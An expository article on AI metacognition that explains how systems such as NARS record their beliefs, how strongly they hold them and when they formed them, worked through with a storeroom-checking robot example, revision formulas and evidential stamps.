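# How AI systems can represent and infer their own beliefs and when those beliefs were formed

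## What it takes to know one's own beliefs and their dates

An AI system has self-knowledge if it can represent its own beliefs and use that information when it reasons and answers people. Logicians and computer scientists worked on this in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for robots that reason in written-out sentences. More recently, researchers have studied similar questions in language models, and much of the work is now called metacognition, a term from psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists metacognition among ten faculties that a generally intelligent system would need, and defines it as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them.

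Take any statement p, such as "the door is locked". A system that knew its own beliefs well could answer four questions about it:

- Do I believe p?
- How strongly do I believe it?
- Why do I believe it?
- Since when have I believed it?

A system that knows what it believes, why, and since when can explain its conclusions to the people who rely on them, and can look for the faulty premise when a conclusion turns out wrong. It can also weigh an old belief against new information, because it knows how old the belief is and how much evidence supported it.

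### Holding a belief and knowing that one holds it

A belief is a statement, true or false, that a system holds to some degree and uses in reasoning or action. AI researchers have long used the word for machines, though some people object to it. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, provided one does it conservatively. Ascribing a belief to a system does not imply that it feels or experiences anything. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, use a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block to make this point. A system can represent the fact that a dish is spicy, and plan to add yoghurt, whether or not it experiences the taste of spice.

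A second-order belief is a belief about one of the system's own beliefs. For example, "I believe the door is locked" is about the believer rather than the door, so it can be true even when the door is open.

Introspection is any process by which a system gets information about its own internal states and uses it in its reasoning or reports. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection* (Konolige, 1985) narrows it from an agent's general ability to reflect on its own cognitive functions to a robot's knowledge of its own beliefs. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (Binder, Chua and colleagues) counts only knowledge that originates in the model's internal states. It excludes whatever the model could have taken from its training data, which makes sense because that data includes a great deal about similar systems.

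A system can store a belief without knowing that it holds it. An alarm controller, for example, may store the entry "door locked" and stay silent because of that entry, without any means of producing the sentence "I believe the door is locked". McCarthy (1997) made the same point about goals in *Todd Moody's Zombies*. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals, a list of intermediate aims that they work through from the top. Such a program acts on its goals, but it cannot form sentences about them unless the stack is "observable and not merely obeyable".

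Second-order beliefs can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* entry gives the case of Kate, who believes she resents her mother because her therapist, whom she trusts, tells her so. She feels no such resentment, and she may be unaware of her real attitude. Contemporary philosophers generally deny that people are infallible about their own minds, or that being in a mental state is enough for knowing about it. Machines can also fail to detect their own states. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) describes a machine that knows it will notice whenever its battery runs low, and another that knows it might not notice, perhaps because a sensor has broken. The second machine is worse at monitoring itself, but it has a correct belief about that weakness and could act on it, for instance by charging on a schedule.

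One can answer the plain question "do I believe p?" without looking inward. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I attend to the same outward facts as I would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency view of self-knowledge. A reasoning program could find out whether it believes p in much the same way, by trying to work out whether p is true.

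That method can't tell a system when it formed a belief. A robot can inspect a door tonight to settle what it now thinks about the door, but it needs some sort of memory to know what it thought last week. It is also doubtful that the method reveals the reasons for a belief, at least in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people routinely misidentified what had influenced them. In one study, subjects said they preferred a product for its quality, when its position among the competing products seemed to have driven the choice. Wilson later conceded that the argument fails where people's conscious thinking does cause their responses, so the experiments don't show that people never know their reasons. Still, a plausible reason that someone comes up with afterwards may differ from the actual one,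 and a machine that reconstructs its reasons on demand runs the same risk.

### Event time, formation time and record time

Dating a belief is harder than it looks because a single belief can have up to three different times attached to it. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, Alice has agreed to meet a friend in a park at the weekend because the forecast is sunny. Suppose, adding days to their example, that she read the forecast on Monday and wrote "Saturday: sunny, park" in her calendar on Tuesday.

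Saturday is the event time, the time the belief is about. Monday is the formation time, when Alice came to hold the belief. Tuesday is the record time, when she wrote this entry. If her friend asks when she started expecting sun, the right answer is Monday, but someone who had only the calendar might well say Tuesday.

On Thursday the forecast changes to rain. Alice now has two predictions with the same event time, and she accepts the prediction of rain because she formed that belief later, on newer evidence. She then revises the decision that depended on sunshine by proposing to meet indoors, and keeps any plans that didn't depend on the weather. Nolte and colleagues apply this to a household robot that has to reschedule washing and hang-drying laundry. To change the right parts of its schedule, the robot must have kept some record of how it arrived at that schedule.

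Now suppose that Alice gets a new phone on Friday, and the phone copies Tuesday's calendar entry but stamps it with Friday's date. Her oldest information has the newest date, so a program that always used the most recent entry would send her to the park in the rain.

Revision, which means combining two judgments on the same statement or changing a belief in light of new evidence, causes a different problem. If on Wednesday, before the forecast changed, a second weather service had also predicted sun, Alice would have become surer. She would have expected sun since Monday, but this firmly only since Wednesday, so "since when?" could reasonably be answered with either day. A program that handles the second forecast by overwriting Monday's entry with a stronger one dated Wednesday can no longer answer "Monday".

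### Explicit beliefs and learned ones

The difficulty of the four questions depends greatly on how a system holds its beliefs. Some systems hold them as explicit statements, including NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a general reasoner that Pei Wang designed to work with too little knowledge, time and memory. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes the formal language NARS uses. In that language, the belief that robins are birds is the statement "robin → bird" with a truth value that summarizes the evidence for and against it. One statement can also be part of another, as "soccer balls are round" is in "John knows that soccer balls are round". The language also has a special term, SELF, for the system itself, so it has all the parts needed to state a second-order belief.

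A system of this kind can begin to answer "do I believe p?" by searching its stored statements. Explicit storage also gives the system something definite to attach a date or a reason to, but it doesn't supply either, so a designer who wants dates has to add a field for them.

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, which are called weights. When the network processes an input, its units take on temporary values called activations. Training has left something in the weights that makes the model answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, but the model has no list that stores this fact as a sentence with a date beside it. Anyone who wants to know what the model believes has to infer it from the weights, from the activations on particular inputs, or from behaviour,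 meaning what the model says and does across many situations.

McCarthy expected machines to have an advantage over people in knowing their own beliefs, since a programmer can make every component of a machine's state readable by the machine's own program. This is a real advantage for a system that stores explicit statements, but it does not help a neural network much, because reading every weight yields only a very long list of numbers. McCarthy gave the reason in the same notes: descriptions at the level of neural states may be good for building theories, but they cannot express what a person or robot actually knows about its situation.

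Binder and colleagues hope that if models can introspect, researchers could ask them about their beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analyzing their internals. But a model's answer is another output of the same network. When Nolte and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it was capable of cognition and introspection, it replied that it did not possess them in the way humans do. That reply might reflect something about the model's internal states, or it might repeat what the model had learned to say about chatbots, and the words alone can't show which. Good tests are also scarce. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition as of March 2026.

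### McCarthy's journal

The idea that a machine should keep a record of its own thinking in order to know its own mind goes back to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that nobody could build an artificial mind without new physics, and that AI researchers had no idea how to give programs awareness or understanding. McCarthy's *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) replied with a sketch of how to do so.

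In this sketch, McCarthy assumes a robot that represents everything it knows and believes as sentences of mathematical logic. The robot can reason only with sentences in one part of its memory, which McCarthy calls its consciousness. Its conclusions go back into consciousness, and some older sentences are moved out to the main memory. Some sentences about the surroundings appear in consciousness automatically, such as the news that someone has come into the room. Others enter because the robot acts to get them, including through mental actions like fetching a sentence from the main memory. On this account, self-awareness needs no separate machinery, because the robot observes its own consciousness and memory, and the resulting sentences about itself enter consciousness like any others.

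McCarthy then lists what such a robot must be able to observe about itself. For example, it should keep "a journal of physical and intellectual events" so that it can look back at what it used to believe, observe and do. A robot's log would normally record physical events, such as bumping into a wall, but McCarthy's journal would also record that the robot drew a conclusion or gave one up. Without such entries, a robot whose beliefs keep changing knows only what it believes now.

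McCarthy gives the journal a single line and doesn't specify its format, how long the robot should keep entries, or which thoughts it should record. He says more about the reasons for beliefs. He expects most of the robot's important beliefs to come from nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion. For example, one might assume that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. Because such beliefs are uncertain, the robot should observe how it reached them and also hold beliefs about them that will help it revise them when needed.

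Two years later McCarthy added that each belief should have a pedigree, a record of the beliefs it came from, so that the robot can revise the belief if one of those changes. Programs called reason maintenance systems already kept pedigrees, but McCarthy thought they had no way to turn a pedigree into sentences that the system could reason with. He wanted a robot that could answer both "Why do I believe p?" and "Why don't I believe p?".

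McCarthy (1995) wrote in the abstract of the fuller paper, *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, that programs with this kind of consciousness did not yet exist, although some had components of it. Nolte and colleagues note that PRODIGY, a planning and learning system, had done something comparable by 1991, but they credit McCarthy with first saying explicitly that a robot needs such a journal to introspect. Their review covers 36 cognitive architectures, computer models of how a mind works, that keep some memory of their own thinking. To qualify, a system had to place its thoughts in time. Attaching a feeling of confidence to each thought or modeling the system's present state, however detailed the model, was not enough.

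### The robot and the storeroom

Suppose a robot checks once at each closing time whether a storeroom is locked. Its clock is a simple counter, and the checks happen at clock times 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. The robot finds the storeroom locked every time except at 20.

| Clock time | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | locked | unlocked | locked | locked | locked | locked | locked | locked |

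Each finding has an obvious event time, the closing at which the robot made the check. The robot also comes to believe that the storeroom is usually locked at closing time, which is not a belief about any one closing. After the check at 80, the manager asks, "Since when have you believed it is usually locked?"

Even a robot that has kept all eight findings with their correct times still has to work out its answer. At 10 it had seen the storeroom locked once and never unlocked. At 20 it had seen one of each, and at 30 it had seen two locked closings and one unlocked, which is still only three checks. The robot may also have stored the findings one by one and not drawn the general conclusion until the manager asked.

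## Recording how strongly a belief is held

To report how strongly it believes a statement, a system has to store a mark beside that statement. Logicians call this mark a truth value. It can be a single label, a number or a pair of numbers, and the designer's choice limits what the system can later report about its belief. The storeroom robot is a useful test case because its evidence is mixed. It found the storeroom locked at seven closings and unlocked at one.

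### From two labels to four

The simplest robot marks each statement true or false. This is enough for a single finding, such as "the storeroom was locked at 10", but it handles ignorance badly. Many two-valued systems follow the closed-world assumption, under which a statement counts as false unless the system knows it to be true. *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) adopts this assumption for an idealized version of the logic in NARS. Under it, a robot that had never visited the storeroom would mark "the storeroom is locked" false, and so would a robot that had just found the door open. Both could report that they don't believe the storeroom is locked, but not whether they have any evidence about it.

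Conflicting evidence causes even more trouble. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a robot that stored "locked" from one sensor and "unlocked" from another for the same closing could prove that the building was on fire.

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for a computer that answers questions from what several sources have told it. The computer gives each basic statement one of these values:

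- **True:** at least one source has asserted the statement and none has denied it.
- **False:** at least one source has denied it and none has asserted it.
- **Inconsistent:** some source has asserted it and some source has denied it.
- **Unknown:** no source has done either.

Belnap called these "told values". *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic* uses the term for information about whether a sentence is true, as distinct from its actual truth. If a robot marks a statement "true" in this sense, the mark means that something has supported the statement and nothing has contradicted it, so the mark is partly a fact about the robot.

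The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* entry describes two rankings of the four values. One ranks them by truth, from "false" at the bottom to "true" at the top, and the other by information, from "unknown" to "inconsistent". When a robot learns that a statement it had marked "unknown" is false, the statement moves down the first ranking and up the second. *Intensional FOL over Belnap's Billatice for Strong-AI Robotics* (Majkić, 2025) proposes using the second ranking to estimate how fast a robot's knowledge grows. In that paper's logic, every basic statement starts out as unknown, and a predicate, such as one for knowing, can apply to a whole statement.

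The same scheme can expose gaps and conflicts in a language model. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether they could verify each proposed answer to a factual question and, separately, whether they could refute it. The tests used two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers. Larger models could do neither for about 11% of the answers, and smaller models for about 20%.

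When Allen and colleagues set those cases aside, the larger models' accuracy score on difficult science questions was 0.70, compared with 0.63 when the models had to judge every answer true or false. The first score leaves out about 41% of the answers, so some of the gain may come just from skipping hard cases. Still, when a model reports "I can argue this both ways", its user learns something that a forced "true" would have hidden.

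The four labels can't show the storeroom robot how strongly the evidence supports a belief. Suppose each check counts as one source for the general statement "the storeroom is locked at closing time". If the robot finds the storeroom locked at the first check and unlocked at the second, the label changes from "true" to "inconsistent", and finding it locked at the next six closings can't change it again. The robot would have the same label if it had found the storeroom locked only once in eight checks.

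### What a single probability hides

A probability can distinguish a storeroom that is locked at seven closings in eight from one that is locked at one in eight, but it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one robot has never checked the storeroom, and another has checked it at 100 closings and found it locked at 50. Both might reasonably give a probability of 0.5 that it will be locked tonight, though only the second has good evidence that it is locked about half the time. If each robot stores only 0.5, neither can report whether it has evidence for that number.

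The difference also affects how they should learn. One more locked closing should change the first robot's estimate a good deal and the second's hardly at all. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, makes the same point by comparing a system that has seen one crow, a black one, with a system that has seen 10,000 black crows. Every crow each system has seen was black, but the first system should be less certain about what that shows. Wang quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but in either case "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

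Probability theory can still represent this difference. A program could store a distribution over the possible rates at which the storeroom is locked, which would be broad for the first robot and narrow for the second. The information is lost only if the designer reduces the distribution to a single number.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, a framework that Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, keeps the amount of evidence visible. Its basic record is called an opinion. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, show how to build one from r observations for a statement and s observations against it:

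- belief b = r/(r + s + W)
- disbelief d = s/(r + s + W)
- uncertainty u = W/(r + s + W)

These three numbers always add to 1. W is a fixed weight, often 2, that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. The opinion also contains a base rate a, the probability that the system would assign with no evidence. To get a single probability, the system calculates b + a·u, which adds to b the fraction of the uncertainty given by the base rate.

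With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, the storeroom robot starts with b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1. After eight checks it has b = 0.7, d = 0.1 and u = 0.2, and its expected probability is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The robot can report separately how strongly its evidence supports the statement, how strongly that evidence opposes it, and how much uncertainty remains because the evidence is limited. An opinion also translates exactly into a Beta distribution, a standard curve for describing uncertainty about an unknown rate.

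Herd and colleagues use opinions to monitor how an agent's beliefs change over time. Such a monitor could warn a robot when its belief that its sensor is reliable has dropped too low to act on. It could also show whether the cause was strong evidence against the sensor or too little evidence for it.

The result depends on the rule for combining opinions. In one artificial example, an agent's belief that its situation was safe dipped briefly and then recovered. Under two rules, the combined belief stayed above a threshold of 0.8 throughout, but under a third it fell below it. A designer who wants an agent to report "I have been confident all along" therefore has to decide how much a brief drop in confidence should count.

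### Frequency and confidence in NARS

NARS gives every belief a pair of numbers. They start from an amount of positive evidence, w+, and an amount of negative evidence, w−, which add up to the total, w. For "crows are black", a black crow is positive evidence and a white crow is negative. For "the storeroom is locked at closing time", each locked closing adds one unit to w+ and each unlocked closing adds one to w−. The statement doesn't need the word "usually", because the first number of the pair does that job:

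- frequency f = w+/w
- confidence c = w/(w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence is the amount of evidence the system has now divided by the amount it will have after k more units arrive. Wang wanted a measure that is zero without evidence and rises toward 1 with each new piece. The constant k limits the comparison to a "near future", because any finite amount of past evidence would be negligible compared with an unlimited amount of future evidence. From here on, k = 1, so one observation gives a confidence of 0.5 and 999 observations give 0.999. Confidence never reaches 1 for a belief drawn from experience.

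When the system has to choose between statements, it combines the pair into an expectation:

e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

Written in terms of evidence, this is e = (w+ + k/2)/(w + k). It pulls the frequency towards 0.5, strongly when there is little evidence and weakly when there is a lot. Wang interprets e as a betting quotient, the rate at which the system would accept a bet on the statement if it had to bet either for or against it. Here are the robot's numbers after each check:

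| Clock time | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked closings / checks | 1/1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 7/8 |
| Frequency f | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| Confidence c | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| Expectation e | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.8125 | 0.833 |

The unlocked closing at time 20 lowered the frequency and the expectation, but it raised the confidence, because confidence increases with any evidence, including evidence against the belief. The expectation e is 0.75 at both time 10 and time 50, although the robot had made only one check by time 10 and five by time 50. A robot that stored only e, or any other single probability, would have lost that difference.

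The pair also determines how far the next check can move the frequency. After eight checks, one more will bring it to 7/9 (0.778) if the storeroom is unlocked, or 8/9 (0.889) if it is locked. Wang calls this range the frequency interval and its width the system's ignorance. Here the ignorance is 1/9, which equals 1 − c. The expectation is the midpoint of the interval.

NARS and subjective logic use different terms for nearly the same quantities. If W equals k, then belief is f × c, disbelief is (1 − f) × c and uncertainty is 1 − c. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probabilities also match. The robot's opinion gave 0.8 and its NARS pair gives 0.833 only because the first calculation used W = 2 and the second used k = 1. The main difference is that a subjective logic opinion can start from a base rate other than 0.5.

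The different records treat the two robots from the probability example as follows:

| Record | No checks | 50 locked and 50 unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | False, under the closed-world assumption | Depends on the designer's rule for mixed evidence |
| Belnap's values | Unknown | Inconsistent |
| Single probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opinion (W = 2) | b = 0, d = 0, u = 1 | b = 0.49, d = 0.49, u = 0.02 |
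| NARS pair (k = 1) | c = 0, f undefined | f = 0.5, c = 0.99 |

### Revision as pooling

Now suppose the robot summarized its first four checks in one judgment and its last four in another. The first four contain three locked closings, so f = 0.75 and c = 4/5 = 0.8. The last four were all locked, so f = 1 and c is again 0.8. NARS merges the two judgments by revision, which adds up their evidence:

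| Judgment | w+ | w | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four checks | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Last four checks | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pooled | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.889 |

NARS stores the pairs rather than the counts, but it can recover the amount of evidence from the confidence, since w = kc/(1 − c). A confidence of 0.8 therefore stands for four units. Putting this into the addition gives the revision rule in terms of the pairs alone:

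- f = [f₁c₁(1 − c₂) + f₂c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]
- c = [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

The new frequency is an average of the old ones, weighted by how much evidence each had. Here the weights are equal, so it falls halfway between 0.75 and 1. The new confidence is never lower than either of the old ones, even when the judgments disagree. The rule applies only if the two judgments share no evidence. Otherwise NARS keeps only the more confident judgment. *NARS implementation in MeTTA* (Isaev, 2024) follows the same policy in a more recent version of the system.

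Pooling ignores the order of the evidence. Four unlocked closings followed by four locked ones would give the same values, f = 0.5 and c = 0.889, as eight closings that alternated. In the first case, someone may have repaired the lock, so the older findings may no longer be a good guide. Isaev's version partly allows for this by dating events. When it uses an event to reason about another moment, it divides the event's confidence by the number of time steps between them. A finding with a confidence of 0.5 would have a confidence of only 0.05 when used ten steps later. This correction needs the events' dates, which f and c do not contain.

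### Support from experience

In NARS, a statement's truth value measures the extent to which the system's own experience supports it, rather than whether it is true in the usual sense of agreeing with the facts. Wang and colleagues define it this way because a system with limited knowledge has no complete description of the world to compare its beliefs with.

Suppose the robot's sensor had jammed at 30 and reported "locked" at every later check, while the storeroom was open. The robot would still have f = 0.875 and c = 0.889. Its belief about the storeroom would be badly wrong, but the numbers would correctly summarize its experience. Another robot that had checked only at 20 would have f = 0 and c = 0.5. The two robots would disagree about the storeroom even though neither had reasoned incorrectly.

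Every NARS truth value therefore contains information about the system itself. A robot that reads a truth value with c = 0.889 beside a statement can report that it has the equivalent of eight observations, seven of them favourable, without separately examining its own mind. But it should not say that it made eight checks, because Wang uses these amounts only as a scale for measuring evidence. A belief can be as strong as if the system had tested it eight times, even though the system inferred it or a person supplied it.

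High confidence means that new evidence will not move the frequency much, not that the frequency is probably right. With the jammed sensor, for example, the robot would grow more confident every night. Like the alarm controller's "door locked" entry, the stored number is not yet a second-order belief.

### Can anyone justify the numbers?

Critics of numerical truth values have long complained that people struggle to supply even one number for each statement, so asking for two seems worse. Wang replies that people struggle mainly because they don't know what the numbers measure. Once the numbers stand for amounts of evidence, people can give them in whatever form they find easiest, such as counts, a frequency or an interval. They can also use words, such as five labels from "almost never" to "almost always", each standing for a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. The top label covers 0.8 to 1,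 which converts to f = 1 and c = 0.8, the same values as the robot's last four checks. The label below it converts to the same values as the first four checks.

This makes the numbers easier to enter but doesn't make them accurate. All five labels give a confidence of 0.8, whether the speaker has watched the door for a week or a decade. Temple University's *Evidence and Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes on NARS, acknowledges that the advantage of measuring evidence numerically is generality, not accuracy.

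A harder objection is that probability theory already offers principled ways to describe uncertainty about a probability, such as assigning a second probability to the claim that the first is correct. Wang answers that the second probability is also an estimate, so it would need a third, and so on without end. Confidence avoids this regress because its value determines how much new evidence will change it. With k = 1, one more unit of evidence changes a confidence of c to 1/(2 − c), so 0.8 becomes 0.833. Wang also objects to the idea of a "correct" probability, because a system that is always open to new evidence can't know that the frequency will ever settle.

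For simple counting, this dispute makes little difference to the results. Wang notes that the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability yields the same interval as NARS if the event has a constant chance of happening and the observations are independent. The expectation e is also the mean of a Beta distribution, so a conventional statistician could get 0.833 for the storeroom by assuming that it has some fixed chance of being locked each night. NARS calculates the number without that assumption, so the number doesn't guarantee that the storeroom will be locked on 83% of future nights. People would have to test in each setting whether NARS's expectations are well calibrated.

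The choice of k can also change which of two outcomes a system judges more likely. Suppose the robot has found one storeroom locked at three checks out of three and another at seven out of eight, and must pick the one more likely to be locked tonight. It picks the first with k = 1 (0.875 against 0.833), but the second with k = 3 (0.77 against 0.75). Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and sees no best value for it.

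The values that NARS assigns to beliefs it derives from other beliefs are harder to justify. Suppose the robot also believes, with f = 0.9 and c = 0.9, that the goods are safe whenever the storeroom is locked. It can deduce that the goods are safe at closing time. Wang's 2001 formula for deduction gives this conclusion a frequency of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.79, which is equivalent to almost four observations. The formula in the 2010 specification gives 0.79 and 0.63, which is equivalent to fewer than two. Wang derives such formulas by deciding what the result should be in extreme cases and then choosing a simple function that fits, though he acknowledges that more than one function usually fits.

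*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a rival system that Goertzel helped to develop. PLN also stores estimates of how common each category is, for instance how many of the things around it are crows. When these estimates are very uncertain, the product of strength and confidence in PLN is often close to the product of frequency and confidence in NARS. When they are well established, PLN's generalizations follow standard probability theory and differ sharply from those of NARS.

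Goertzel also suspects that NARS relies on hidden assumptions of independence. The 2010 specification does assume that the numbers in its formulas are independent, and it treats separate evidence as enough to guarantee this. Separate evidence doesn't seem to be enough, because the robot's checks at 40 and 50 are separate pieces of evidence but would share an error if the same jammed sensor produced both.

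Finally, Wang's betting interpretation gives the robot only limited protection against bets that exploit its beliefs. The expectations of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so nobody could exploit the robot by betting on that pair alone. But Wang accepts that the system's beliefs as a whole don't fit any single probability distribution, since each rests on its own body of evidence. By a standard result in probability theory, someone who could bet on many related statements at the robot's stated rates could make the robot certain to lose.

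## Recording when a belief was formed and what it rests on

NARS can pool two judgments only if they rest on separate evidence, but a judgment's frequency and confidence don't show where its evidence came from or when it arrived. NARS therefore also attaches a stamp to each sentence, which lists the inputs behind the belief and gives the belief a date. The storeroom robot needs both to tell its manager when it began to believe that the storeroom is usually locked.

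### What a NARS stamp contains

NARS's *Class Stamp*, a page of programmers' documentation for an early version of the system, describes three main parts:

- **Serial number:** The system numbers its inputs with a single running counter, so each input sentence gets a number of its own.
- **Evidential base:** A sentence that the system derives inherits the serial numbers of its parents, meaning the sentences it came from. The program cuts this list off at a maximum length.
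- **Creation time:** This is the reading of the system's clock when the system created the sentence.

Suppose the robot's eight findings are its only inputs, so that they get the numbers 1 to 8. The robot pools its two four-check judgments one tick after the last check. The stamps would then look like this:

| Belief | Evidential base | Creation time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding at clock time 30 | 3 | 30 |
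| Judgment from the first four checks | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40 |
| Judgment from the last four checks | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 80 |
| Pooled judgment | 1 to 8 | 81 |

A serial number only identifies an input. The robot can turn "3" back into "I found the storeroom locked at 30" only if it has kept the input itself. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) mentions an "experience file" that could hold everything the system has received since it started.

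The evidential base also leaves out the reasoning steps between the inputs and the belief. To record those steps, a system needs something closer to McCarthy's pedigree, which truth maintenance systems provide by linking each belief to its immediate premises.

### Counting evidence twice

The evidential base matters most when two judgments look independent but aren't. Suppose the robot reaches its judgment from the first four checks (f = 0.75, c = 0.8) by two different routes and then pools the two copies. The revision rule would count the same four checks twice, turning three locked closings in four into six in eight. The frequency would stay at 0.75, but the confidence would rise from 0.8 to 0.889, which the robot should reach only after eight real checks.

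Each further round would double the evidence. After ten rounds the robot would have the equivalent of 4,096 observations and a confidence of 0.9998. The belief would then hardly respond to new evidence. One more unlocked closing should lower the frequency from 0.75 to 0.6, but the inflated belief's frequency would still be 0.750 to three decimal places.

NARS prevents this by comparing the two stamps before it merges them. If they share any serial number, the merge function returns nothing and the system does not pool the judgments. Wang applies the same test to the premises of other inferences, to avoid circular reasoning. *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, by Hammer and Lofthouse, describes a later version designed for practical use that keeps the test.

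The length limit can make the test miss repeated evidence. NARS merges two lists by taking numbers from each in turn, and drops whatever doesn't fit. If a stamp could hold only four numbers, the pooled judgment in the table above would keep 1, 2, 5 and 6. The robot could then count its third check twice, because 3 is no longer on the list. It would end up with eight locked closings in nine and a confidence of 0.9, after only eight checks.

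Wang accepts such errors as inevitable for a system with limited memory, though a longer list makes them rarer. One version, *NARS Python* (Hahm, 2020), limits the list to 30 numbers, and another, *Non-Axiomatic Logic in Prolog* (Wang, Hammer and Miles, 2012), limits it to 20,000.

Raising the limit would not help when evidence leaves the system and comes back. Suppose the robot tells a guard that the storeroom is usually locked, the guard writes this in a logbook, and the robot later reads the logbook. NARS gives every input a new number, even when it has received the same sentence before. It would therefore count the logbook entry as independent evidence, although the entry only repeats the robot's own belief.

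### The date of a revised belief

When NARS pools two beliefs formed at different times, it must give the result a date. narust-158, a Rust reimplementation of OpenNARS 1.5.8, reproduces the original program's comments on this and includes test cases from actual runs. In one test case, a belief dated 34 that rests on input 4 merges with a belief dated 14 that rests on inputs 1, 2 and 3. The merged belief rests on all four inputs and is dated 35, the time of the merger.

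The program stamps inputs, conclusions from one premise and conclusions from two premises with the current time. A revised belief has two premises, so it gets the date of the revision, not the dates of its premises. In the terms of Alice's calendar, NARS's creation time is a record time. It matches the formation time only if the system has not revised or restated the belief since forming it.

A belief's creation date can be misleading when the belief was inferred from a single premise, because the inference gives the conclusion a new date without adding any evidence. A finding from last month, slightly reworded, looks as if it arrived today. This is harmless if the system uses the date only for bookkeeping. But NARS's *Class TruthFunctions*, documentation for an early version, lists a form of revision "weighted by time difference", which takes the creation times of the two truth values as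 inputs. Such a rule could give too much weight to old evidence in a recently created belief.

NARS keeps both premises after a revision, so the earlier dates aren't lost at once. OpenNARS 3.1.0 stores several beliefs about the same statement as long as their evidential bases differ. After the check at 80, the robot may therefore still have the judgment it made at 50, with its original date.

Whether it does depends on how many beliefs it can store about one statement. If the robot pools each finding with its latest judgment, eight checks produce eight single-check judgments and seven pooled ones. All 15 would fit in the Prolog version, which has room for 28, but not in Hahm's version, where a table holds five by default. When a table is full, OpenNARS 3.1.0 removes the entry with the lowest priority, which could well be the one the manager is asking about.

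### Valid time and transaction time

Database designers faced a similar problem and solved it by keeping two dates for each fact. Valid time is when the fact holds in the world, and transaction time is when the database stored it. To correct an entry, the database marks it as superseded on a certain date and adds a new one, so the earlier version is still on record.

Tamargo, a computer scientist who works on changes to legal rules, gives an example that shows why one date isn't enough. A city decides that all taxis licensed since 2015 must be yellow. A couple of years later, say in 2017, it adds a rule that taxis licensed from 2018 onwards must be black. The yellow rule therefore applies only to licences from 2015 to 2017, but this became true only when the city passed the second rule. A database could store the change like this:

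| Colour | Valid time (year of licence) | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2015 onwards | 2015 to 2017 |
| Yellow | 2015 to 2017 | 2017 onwards |
| Black | 2018 onwards | 2017 onwards |

Today the database would return "black" for a taxi licensed in 2019. It could also report that in 2016 it would have returned "yellow". To report its own past beliefs, a system needs to be able to determine what it would have answered at an earlier time.

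For a belief, valid time corresponds to event time and transaction time to record time. Wang's 2010 specification gives a belief about an event both a happening time and a creation time, but implementations of NARS don't always include both. The stamps in narust-158 have a creation time but no event time. Hammer and Lofthouse give each event an occurrence time and a list of input numbers, but their description of an event includes no creation time.

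The formation time can differ from both dates. Alice's calendar entry has Saturday as its valid time and Tuesday as its transaction time, and she would need a third field for Monday, when she read the forecast. The delay between forming a belief and recording it is usually shorter for a program, which can store a belief as soon as it derives it. If the program does this and never overwrites the first entry, that entry's transaction time is also the formation time.

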